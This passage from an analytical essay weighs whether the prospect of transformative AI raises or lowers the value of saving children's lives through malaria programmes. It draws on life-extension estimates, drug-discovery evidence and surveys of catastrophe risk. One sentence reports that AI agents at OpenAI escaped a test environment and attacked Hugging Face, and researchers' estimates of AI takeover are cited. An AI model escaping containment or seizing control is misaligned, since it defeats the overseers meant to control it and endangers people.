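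The second reason is harder to quantify, because nobody can identify the children who would have died without the medicine. GiveWell used children recently discharged from hospital with severe malaria or anaemia as a stand-in. Kenyan researchers found that 9.3% of under-fives treated in hospital for severe anaemia died within a year, compared with about 0.35% of under-fives generally. From studies like this, GiveWell guessed that 20% of the deaths averted in one year are among children the programme had already saved the year before. That overlap reduces the five-year total from 12,500 deaths averted to about 11,100. If the overlap were 40%, the overstatement in the five-year total would be 22%.

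Children in hospital are a questionable stand-in for children saved by the medicine, which is meant to prevent severe illness. Children in hospital have already been severely ill, and this may have left lasting damage. But surviving severe malaria might also give them some immunity. GiveWell says it doesn't know which effect is larger.

Studies of malaria prevention provide some direct evidence. GiveWell looked at 13 trials that tracked people after they stopped receiving preventive malaria drugs. If the drugs had only postponed deaths by a few months, deaths and severe malaria should have jumped afterwards. In most of the trials they didn't, though many were too small to detect a modest jump. Six studies followed children for more than five years after they had bed nets early in life. In the longest, about 85% of the children who always slept under nets were alive at 22, compared with about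 70% of those who never did. Families chose whether to use the nets, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The other five studies followed up randomised trials for six to ten years and found no sign that deaths had merely moved to later ages.

A saved child's chance of living until transformative AI arrives depends on whether the programme continues. GiveWell's model implies that 13% of the children saved in the first year would have died in the second without more medicine. If a donor pays for one round and nobody pays for the next, a saved child's chance of living five more years is nearer 85% than 98%, and the expected gain from AI falls by about an eighth. If the rounds continue, most of these children survive, but each costs more to save because some would have died more than once without the medicine. A cost of $5,000 per death averted becomes about $5,600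 per distinct child under GiveWell's best guess, and $25,000 in the worst case.

Saving the same person repeatedly is less wasteful if transformative AI arrives soon. Without transformative AI, paying five times to keep a frail child alive for five years is a poor way to buy sixty years of life. But if medicine that could cure the child arrives at the end of those five years, all five payments were needed to keep the child alive until then.

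GiveWell is also uneasy about giving less weight to children with a lower life expectancy, because it would then have to value a child in Sweden above a child in Burkina Faso. Adjusting for AI raises the same problem, because people in rich countries are more likely to live until arrival and will probably get the treatments first.

### Would AI have saved the child anyway?

Someone who expects AI to go well might conclude that malaria nets are a waste of money because AI will soon save the same children without donations. A first-year university student accounted for this objection in a 2026 online calculator that compares a career in AI safety with donations to GiveWell's charities. The student assumed that AI that goes well would end poverty and malaria within a few years, and that a donation would then keep only about 10% of its value, a figure the student admits to making up. With a 28.5%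 chance of this outcome, a donation is worth 74% of the usual figure, and the cost of saving a life rises from $4,000 to $5,400.

A malaria net hung in 2028 prevents deaths in 2028, 2029 and perhaps 2030. If AI leads to a perfect malaria vaccine in 2031, the vaccine does nothing for a child who died in 2029. The objection that AI will end malaria anyway therefore applies only to deaths that would have happened after arrival, which here means the arrival of whatever ends malaria where the child lives.

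Suppose a grant averts deaths evenly from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030, and AI ends malaria in that district in the middle of 2030. One-sixth of those deaths would have been averted without the grant, so it keeps 83% of its value. Replacing the calculator's 10% with 83% raises its overall result from 74% to about 95%. If malaria ends after 2030, the discount for this outcome disappears. These figures exclude any years people live after transformative AI arrives.

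It is also difficult to believe both that AI will soon make nets redundant and that new medicine will take decades to reach poor countries. To make nets redundant, AI would have to produce new medicine and get it to those countries very quickly. In that case, a child whom a net saves in 2028 is also more likely to get treatments for ageing, which makes the net more valuable. If the medicine takes decades to arrive, it won't save the children who are about to die there.

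The objection is much stronger against money spent later. A fund that plans to buy nets in 2040 may find no malaria left to prevent. The objection also applies to research that would produce a vaccine in fifteen years, and to the part of a programme's value that comes from children earning more as adults.

### The precedent from medicine

Keeping people alive until better medicine arrives has worked before. In the early 1990s doctors could treat some of the infections that killed people with AIDS and slow the virus a little, but they expected nearly all their patients to die of the disease. In 1996 they began to combine several drugs, which stopped the virus from multiplying and turned HIV into a condition people can live with for decades. A patient whom doctors kept alive from 1993 until the new drugs arrived in 1996 may have gained thirty years, though anyone estimating the benefit in 1993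 would have counted about three.

Health economists call the value of surviving long enough to use the next treatment "real option value". Standard cost-effectiveness estimates leave it out because they assume medicine will stay as it is. To include it, economists estimate how many more patients the current treatment keeps alive until a given date, how likely a better treatment is by then, and how many years it would add. They usually base these estimates on past falls in death rates or on drugs that companies are already testing.

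For example, a cancer drug might raise the chance of being alive in three years from 20% to 50%. If there is a 40% chance of a better drug by then, and it would add ten years, the option value is 30% × 40% × 10, or 1.2 years. If surviving those three years instead gave the patient a 10% chance of 1,400 post-arrival years, the gain would be 30% × 10% × 1,400, or 42 years. In both cases, a trial can measure the 30-point increase in survival. The 40% and the ten years could be based on drugs in development, but no comparable evidence supports the 10% or the 1,400.

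HIV also shows that people can die waiting for a treatment that already exists. Large public programmes in southern Africa began to offer the combination drugs only in the mid-2000s, so a Malawian with HIV in 1996 had to survive most of another decade to benefit. Many died untreated before then.

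## Estimating how long and how well survivors would live

Only a complete halt to ageing would give a survivor the 1,400 years of life after transformative AI arrives in the base example. Smaller breakthroughs, even some that would be the greatest in medical history, would barely change the ordinary figure of sixty years.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year. Bostrom takes 0.07% and supposes that medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently. With a constant yearly risk of death, the average remaining life is one divided by the risk, so people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. A rate of 0.05% would give 2,000 years, and 0.08% would give 1,250.

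At a constant 0.07% annual risk of death, people would live 1,400 years on average, but their lifespans would vary widely. About 7% would die in the first century and half within 990 years, while one in ten would live beyond 3,300.

The calculation assumes that medicine stops ageing and gives people who are already old the death rate of a twenty-year-old. It assumes no progress against accidents, violence and suicide, which cause most deaths at that age in rich countries. Bostrom calls the figure conservative partly because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections and treat depression. He also leaves out stranger possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers.

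The figure is less conservative for the people whom malaria charities save. A young adult in the DRC faces more danger from infections, roads, childbirth and armed groups than one in Denmark, and a treatment for ageing would remove none of that danger. In the Malawian life table, a 40-year-old man's risk of dying is about 0.83% a year. If medicine stopped his ageing and did nothing else, he would live another 120 years on average. Much of his risk comes from diseases that doctors in richer places already prevent or treat, so AI that could stop ageing would probably reduce it too. But to get 1,400 years, a survivor would need both the treatment and the safety of a rich country for more than a millennium. If wars and other disasters added 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of death, the average would fall to about 590 years.

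### What a smaller breakthrough would give

Bostrom's case of only 20 extra years might arise if ageing itself stayed untreated. In an essay on the economics of AGI, Coey (2026) estimates that a 70-year-old American whose risk of death stopped rising with age could expect about 50 more years instead of 15. Coey also notes that rapamycin, the most effective drug in a US government programme that tests life-extending treatments on mice, lengthens their lives by about 10%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guesses in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could double the human lifespan to 150.

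The table below uses each of these in the base example, where transformative AI arrives in five years and catastrophe and the good outcome each have a 10% chance. The saved child is two now and would be seven when it arrives.

| What the medicine does | Post-arrival years | Expected years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10% to lifespan, as rapamycin does in mice | 61 | 55 |
| Adds 20 years | 75 | 57 |
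| Holds the death rate at that of a 70-year-old American | about 113 | 60 |
| Doubles lifespan to 150 | 143 | 63 |
| Holds the death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 | 189 |

Only the last row is far from sixty years. A lifespan of 150 would give the child 88 more years than an ordinary life, so a 10% chance of it adds about nine years on average. The 10% chance of catastrophe removes five and a half, leaving a net gain of only about three years. A donor who values averting a death at several times the usual amount because of AI is therefore betting that medicine will stop ageing almost completely.

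Life extension might come in stages. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that extreme life extension deserved serious attention at a time when several leading researchers expected a gain of about 30% at most. "Escape velocity" is the point at which research adds more than a year of remaining life for every year that passes. People who reach it live long enough to get each better treatment, so a survivor could live for centuries even if the first treatments were modest. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 years might be enough for most people alive today to reach this point, but he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it, and he gives no probability.

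### The argument for fast progress

Amodei's essay is the best-known source for the idea of a "compressed 21st century", in which AI produces the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies. These would design experiments and direct lab robots and human assistants, as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

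Amodei's main reason is that, by his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Small groups of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, tend to make these discoveries, and could often have made them much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He takes this as a sign that more talent would speed up discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

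He also thinks trials would delay this less than people expect. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months because the vaccines plainly worked.

The weakest part of Amodei's forecast is the step from biology in general to ageing. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But most of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, as he acknowledges, and that part cannot be repeated. He also says that drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, well above Coey's 10% for the best-tested drug in mice. He says his list of predictions isn't based on any rigorous method, and as head of Anthropic he benefits when people expect a lot from AI. His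 later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the earlier one as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. His forecast therefore helps a donor estimate what happens if AI goes well, but it is not evidence that it will.

### What AI has done for medicine since

AI has made the early stages of drug discovery faster. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes the first drug to complete a mid-stage trial after AI chose both its biological target and its molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing, which usually takes three or four years. Lung function improved more at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients.

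Approvals have been slower. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full US approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug awaiting a decision in early 2027, though people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug because its discoverers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning. China conditionally approved Mprosevir, an AI-assisted COVID-19 drug, in 2026. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that an AI model narrowed more than 100 promising molecules to nine within days. It still took three and a half years to get from discovering the candidate to finishing trials.

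AI may also be choosing better drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports, from limited data, that companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs from phase 2 trials, against 29% for the whole industry. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* estimates that about 10% of drugs entering trials succeed. If nothing else changed, the better phase 2 rate would raise this to about 15%. But as Asimov Press points out, a higher success rate does not shorten the trial.

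These results are only weak evidence about Amodei's prediction, because the drugs now finishing trials came from AI systems of several years ago, which were far less capable than the ones he had in mind. The results do show that AI can take years off the search for a drug while the later stages remain slow. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, argues that compressing decades of biology would also require much faster experiments and better data.

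### What the record of human lifespans shows

The best-known case against radical life extension is a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging* by longtime life expectancy researcher Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They examined the places where people live longest and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed considerably since 1990. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* describes the stir the paper caused among people who hope to live longer.

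They also calculated that if life expectancy had kept up with predictions of radical life extension, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Olshansky said he hoped readers would find this ridiculous. Under Bostrom's assumption, about 91% of twenty-year-olds would live to 150.

Most of the more recent work also finds that gains are slowing. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s but by only 55 in 2018–2019, and women's gains fell from about 72 days to 35. In the regions with the longest lives, gains hardly slowed, which suggests that Europeans haven't reached a fixed limit. But even there, men gained only about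 two and a half months a year, which would add twelve and a half years over sixty years.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) forecasts life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000. Life expectancy rose by almost half a year with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For the later generations, the forecast gains are 37–52% slower, mainly because so few people now die young that reducing early deaths further would add little. Even if death rates improved twice as much as expected, the gains would not return to their earlier pace.

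This is strong evidence that ordinary medical progress won't produce centuries of life. It is much weaker evidence about a treatment for ageing, because nobody in the data had one. Olshansky's paper allows for such a treatment, since its conclusion holds unless someone finds a way to slow ageing markedly. Fight Aging!, a website that supports longevity research, replies in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* that a new industry is now trying to do this, but concedes that none of the industry's treatments has reached patients on any large scale.

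The reasons for hope come from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, and how researchers are trying to clear out damaged cells and reset old ones. Coey adds that the risk of death rises little or not at all with age in naked mole-rats and some turtles, so ageing at the human rate is not biologically inevitable. But researchers are still far from knowing how to stop ageing in people, and the drug with the best results in mice lengthens their lives by about a tenth.

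A donor who wants a probability has to go beyond this evidence. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance of radical life extension if AI catastrophe is avoided. If that chance were 5%, the chance of the good outcome would fall from 10% to 1%, and the expected total would fall from 189 years to 68. That is still above sixty, but only because the example assumes a lifespan of 1,400 years in the good outcome. With a lifespan of 150 years instead, the total would be 55.

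### How anyone would know that a treatment worked

A trial could detect a treatment far sooner if it made old people young again than if it only slowed ageing. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people aged 70, whose risk of dying is about 2% a year, and treat half of them. About 40 of the untreated thousand would die within two years. If the treatment gave people the death rate of a twenty-year-old, only one or two of the treated thousand would die in that time, and the difference would be obvious without statistical analysis.

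If the treatment only stopped the risk from rising, about 40 treated people would die. The untreated group would have about 44 deaths, because the risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need a much larger or longer trial. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers see whether a treatment was working before there were enough deaths to show it.

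Even the first trial would show only that death rates were low for two years, not that they would stay low for centuries or that the treatment had no harmful effects after fifty years. At arrival, there would be good evidence for an extra decade or two of life, but the rest of the 1,400 years would still be extrapolation.

### Whether the treatment would reach the child

Poor countries have usually had to wait for new medicine, as southern Africa did for the HIV drugs. The United States began giving infants a conjugate vaccine against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia, in 2000. Rwanda introduced it in 2009, the DRC in 2011 and Zambia in 2013. The real delays were longer, because a national introduction doesn't reach every village in its first year.

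Neil Buddy Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helps poor countries buy cheaper medicines, and chairs a trust that helps to govern Anthropic. Gawel (2025) reports in *'Cataclysmic' aid cuts offer chance to rethink future, not recreate past* that Shah described a lag of 10 to 20 years before many technologies reach poor countries, and asked whether AI would repeat it or let those countries leap ahead. As an example of how quickly health can improve, he gave Malawi, where life expectancy rose from about 42 in 2000 to 64 a generation later. Much of the progress against HIV depended on international funds that guaranteed large orders, which persuaded drug companies to sell at low prices. Those funds now have less money, and Shah expected a gap of several billion dollars in global health budgets.

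Amodei is more hopeful. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort, but his reasons are mostly about infectious disease. A vaccine that works after one dose is easy to deliver, and scientists could wipe out mosquitoes by spreading a gene through them, without treating any people. A treatment for ageing would have to reach every person, perhaps repeatedly for life, which makes it more like dialysis or cancer care than a vaccination campaign. Poor countries have done much worse at providing those treatments than at providing vaccines.

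Extending lives may also be expensive. Coey expects that people in rich countries would spend a large and growing share of national income on longer lives. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. Ten years of that growth would raise $2,000 to about $12,400, but he does not think it would happen by default.

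In June 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for research and projects on global health in a world with transformative AI. In the call, programme officer Deena Mousa warns that AI could speed up the search for new molecules but have much less effect on lab work, clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. The main obstacle would then be approving treatments and getting them to the global poor. Poor countries would need places to run trials, regulators able to review large numbers of new drugs, and medical data on their own populations. Mousa says that some of these take a long time to build, which is a reason to start before the medicine exists.

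*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* estimates that life expectancy in 2023 was 66 years for women in sub-Saharan Africa and 84 for women in high-income countries. The gap for men was 16 years. Much of what is needed to close these gaps already exists, and a treatment for ageing would have to reach people through the same clinics.

### A late treatment and no treatment

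A delay in access matters very little for a small child. In the table below, someone with full access has a 10% chance of the good outcome, and any catastrophe still happens in five years. The table compares immediate access with a 20-year lag and with a 30% chance of ever getting the treatment, using survival figures for Malawi. The lag figures for adults are approximate.

| Age now | Full access in 5 years | Full access in 25 years | 30% chance of access in 5 years |
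|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 187 | 183 | 94 |
| 40 | 165 | 137 | 73 |
| 70 | 130 | about 30 | 48 |

With the 20-year lag, the toddler loses four expected years of life, because about 94% of toddlers would still be alive when the treatment came. They would be 27 by then and would barely have begun to age, so even a treatment that could slow ageing but not reverse it would come in time. The 70-year-old loses a hundred, because few people live to 95.

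The 30% chance of access halves the toddler's total, since it cuts the chance of the good outcome from 10% to 3%. Adding the 20-year lag takes off only about one more year. For malaria charities, whether treatment reaches Kinshasa or Lusaka within the child's lifetime therefore matters more than how long it takes. The historical lags of one or two decades are mildly reassuring, but they come from medicines that did arrive, so they are poor evidence about the chance that a treatment never arrives.

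A donor whose 10% already includes a 25% chance of access, as in the earlier example, should replace the 25% with 30%, which would raise the total from 189 years to about 216.

The 30% is a guess and could be too high or too low. If AI has stopped ageing, it may also have made rich countries so wealthy that treating everyone would cost them almost nothing, but governments have often declined to pay for things they could afford.

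### How good the years would be

AI could also make each year of life better, even if no one solves ageing. Bostrom accounts for this by giving a year of life after superintelligence more weight than a year before it, and in one set of cases he assumes it is twice as good.

GiveWell's weights, which value a year of life at about 2.3 doublings of consumption, offer a check on the factor of two. In Amodei's dream scenario, incomes grow about sixfold in ten years, which is 2.6 doublings. If consumption rises in step with income, each year is then worth 2.3 + 2.6 = 4.9 doublings, a little over twice as much as before. GiveWell didn't design its weights for income changes this large, so this checks only the order of magnitude. The weights also suggest that money alone won't make life many times better, because each doubling adds the same amount. An income a hundred times higher would make a year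 worth about four times as much.

Abundance can offset a risk of catastrophe even if lifespans stay the same. If AI kills everyone in five years with probability e, and a child saved today otherwise lives an ordinary lifespan, the years after the first five must be on average 1/(1 − e) times as good as usual for saving the child to be worth as much as usual. Those years must be about 11% better if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and twice as good if it is 50%.

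A donor who thinks radical life extension is impossible and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would expect the child to live 54.5 years, less than the ordinary sixty. If the years after transformative AI arrives are twice as good, that expected life is worth 104 ordinary years. If there is only a 30% chance that the child shares in the abundance, it is worth about 69. These higher values require prosperity to spread to poor countries, but no discovery about ageing.

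The benefits of AI might not reach poor countries. Mousa's call for proposals describes one future in which AI ends global poverty and another in which it removes one of the ways poor countries have grown richer in the past. Factories could move back to rich countries, and AI could do the remote work that poorer ones now sell. Governments in poor countries would then collect less tax from workers and have less to spend on clinics. In that case, a saved child might live about sixty years, in a country poorer than it would have been without AI.

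How good the extra years are also depends on what the medicine does to the body. A treatment that held people at the death rate of a seventy-year-old would give them fifty more years, but probably with a seventy-year-old's aches and illnesses. One that kept their bodies at age twenty would give them more and better years. Amodei hopes that AI would also cure most mental illness and make ordinary experience richer. There is even less evidence for that than for treatments for ageing, which have at least lengthened the lives of mice.

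## Allowing for catastrophe

Most of the examples so far put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. That matches the median answer in the most recent large survey of AI researchers, but individual estimates range from under 0.01% to over 95%. Many of the questions used to get these numbers also cover outcomes that a saved child could survive.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The lowest well-known group estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on various dangers to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90%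 of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, where events could soon prove them wrong.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The median respondent that year gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the same median. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart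 et al., 2024) reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The next survey, in December 2024, produced a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question, and only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. Worried researchers may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

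The answers also predate July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A small survey since then doesn't show an obvious jump in concern. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is within the 2023 range, though the question was different.

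The newest forecasts from a standing panel come from May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
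| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasters tend to expect too little from AI, as their forecasts for software tasks showed. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert also expected a score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a system reached it soon after the survey closed. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on slow progress, but a weaker reason to doubt the 10%, which already assumes rapid progress.

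People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. These groups are self-selected. Before a public event at Harvard about the danger from AI, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

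*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Asking AI systems doesn't provide an independent opinion, though, because they presumably learned from text that discusses these same surveys.

### The case for near-certain catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for a much higher figure in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say developers can't choose or check the goals that AI systems acquire in training. In their view, a system much more capable than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, very few possible goals would allow humans to survive, and if the first such system turned out badly, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. In Scripps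 News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares calls the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome.

Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in computer science and microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to make a lethal virus would probably fail, because everything from its genetic sequence to the order of assembly has to be right. This is a fair point about one route to extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about systems far better at such work than any human. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test their claim. Her objection is harder to answer, since the evidence that would settle the matter would arrive too late to be useful. It is a reason not to be confident in a risk estimate of 0.01% as well as one of 95%.

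The claim is also conditional. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), MIRI's Aaron Scher says that superintelligent AI would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it with current methods and understanding. A donor who accepts this but expects governments to prevent such AI from being built should keep e near 95% and lower p, the chance that transformative AI comes in the child's lifetime.

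### What these forecasts mean for one child

Catastrophe in the formula means that nearly everyone dies. The questions above ask about something broader:

| Who answered | When | What counts | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
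| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Yudkowsky | Listed in 2025 | "Doom", which people define differently | Over 95% |

AI could disempower humans without killing anyone. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control, and that the future might still not be bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die, and that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance of a takeover within ten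 years at 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about the deaths. On these estimates, a saved child would have about a 17% chance of dying in a takeover within that time.

The expected loss also depends on when a catastrophe happens. The earlier examples put it five years away, but a forecast for 2100 includes disasters that would come after the child had lived most of an ordinary life. Suppose a two-year-old is saved in 2028 and would live until 2088 without a catastrophe. Under the expert panel's figures for rapid progress, the child loses about 3.2 expected years if catastrophes are spread evenly between the dates in the panel's forecasts and kill everyone, or about 0.3 if each kills only a tenth of humanity. Both losses are smaller than the 5.5 years that a 10% chance of catastrophe removes when it is only five years away.

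So the median researcher's worry makes little difference to the value of a malaria net, even assuming the early date and no chance of a good outcome. A donor who believes the superforecasters can ignore the loss, because a 0.38% chance of losing 55 years is an expected loss of about eleven weeks.

### Combining catastrophe with life extension

The next table applies the formula to a low, a middle and a high estimate, and then to Yudkowsky's. It assumes that transformative AI arrives in five years. The columns vary g, the chance of the good outcome, and Z, the years lived after arrival. A Z of 143 represents a lifespan of 150, and a Z of 1,400 represents a complete halt to ageing. Totals below the ordinary sixty years are in bold.

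| Chance of catastrophe | g = 0.1%, Z = 143 | g = 0.1%, Z = 1,400 | g = 1%, Z = 143 | g = 1%, Z = 1,400 | g = 5%, Z = 143 | g = 5%, Z = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **59.5** | 60.8 | 60.3 | 73 | 64 | 127 |
| 10% | **55** | **56** | **55** | 68 | **59** | 122 |
| 50% | **33** | **34** | **33** | **46** | **37** | 100 |
| 95% | **8** | **9** | **9** | **21** | **12** | 75 |

If ageing stops completely and the child has a 5% chance of benefiting, averting the death is worth more than usual in every row, including Yudkowsky's. If the medicine only doubles lifespans, every total in the table falls below sixty once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%.

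The bottom right cell is possible but strange, because if catastrophe has a 95% chance, a 5% chance of the good outcome means that every future without a catastrophe brings radical life extension to this child. In general, a higher e leaves less probability for g. The earlier example multiplied the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a 50% chance that life extension follows and a 25% chance that it reaches the child. With those two figures and a complete halt to ageing, the total stays above sixty years until the chance of catastrophe reaches about 75%. This threshold falls to 23% if the chance of life extension is 5% instead of 50%, and to about 6% if it is 1%.

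Two donors who agree that catastrophe has a 30% chance could therefore reach opposite answers because only one of them thinks ageing is curable. Whether it is curable matters at least as much to this calculation as the chance of catastrophe, which is the subject of most public argument about AI.

### The argument that saving a life becomes eight times less cost-effective

Some people who expect catastrophe soon draw the opposite conclusion from the one Bostrom's work suggests. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant recalled that GiveWell treats saving a life as adding about 40 years. The participant argued that if humanity will be extinct in five years, saving a life adds only five years and is one-eighth as cost-effective. A charity that would ordinarily look good at £5,000 per life (in 2020s prices) would then have to save lives for £625 each to look as good.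 The participant suggested comparing charities by the cost of each year of good life instead, and thought that treating severe depression or reducing the suffering of chickens looked more promising on that basis.

The arithmetic is right for someone who is certain of extinction in five years. With the sixty years used here for a saved toddler, the reduction would be larger, since five years is a twelfth of sixty.

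If extinction is certain, g is exactly zero, but the result changes quickly as g rises above zero. With the same 40 years and five-year deadline, a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of 1,400 post-arrival years give an expected benefit of 5 + 14 = 19 years, so saving the life is about half as cost-effective as usual. If the chance of the good outcome is 2.5%, with extinction otherwise, the total is back to 40 years.

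A donor could defend something close to the eightfold fall by holding that g is tiny even in futures without a catastrophe, because ageing is too hard to stop or the treatment would never reach a poor child. Using the earlier figures of 50% and 25%, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% gets a g of about 0.6% and a total of 16 years for a toddler, down from sixty by a factor of nearly four. If they also put the chance of life extension at 5%, the total is about 8.5 years, a fall by a factor of seven.

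The other defence is to give much less weight to the later years of very long lives. If years beyond the child's next hundred count for nothing, even a 5% chance of the good outcome adds less than five years, and the total stays below ten. How heavily to discount those years depends on values rather than on forecasts of AI.

A pessimist who relies on neither defence and still thinks malaria nets have lost most of their value has probably left the good outcome out of the calculation. Even with a 1% chance, that outcome adds more than everything else in the sum, because the chance is multiplied by 1,400. It is easy to leave out because 1% seems negligible.

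### When the average rises and most children die

In a LessWrong discussion of Nardo's model, one commenter thought that AI would kill everyone in most futures but greatly lengthen lives in some, so it would substantially lower the median lifespan while perhaps raising the mean. The commenter wasn't sure what to make of that. Nardo was more hopeful but said the argument for saving lives was persuasive even with an 80% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of extreme longevity and welfare, and a 10% chance of business as usual.

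Suppose 1,000 two-year-olds are saved today, transformative AI arrives in five years, and those who get the medicine live another 1,400 years on average after that. Averaged over the possible futures, 800 of the children die at seven, 100 live ordinary lives of about sixty more years, and 100 live 1,405 more years on average. The mean is about 150 more years per child, with more than nine-tenths of that coming from the 100 children in the good outcome, while the median is five.

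Nearly all of the 1,000 children would share one fate, however, since an extinction that kills one kills the rest. Donors usually manage gambles by spreading their money over many cases. A charity that treats thousands of patients with a drug that works one time in ten can expect to help hundreds. But saving another thousand children doesn't raise the chance that any of them reaches the good outcome. In 80% of futures, the whole donation buys five years per child.

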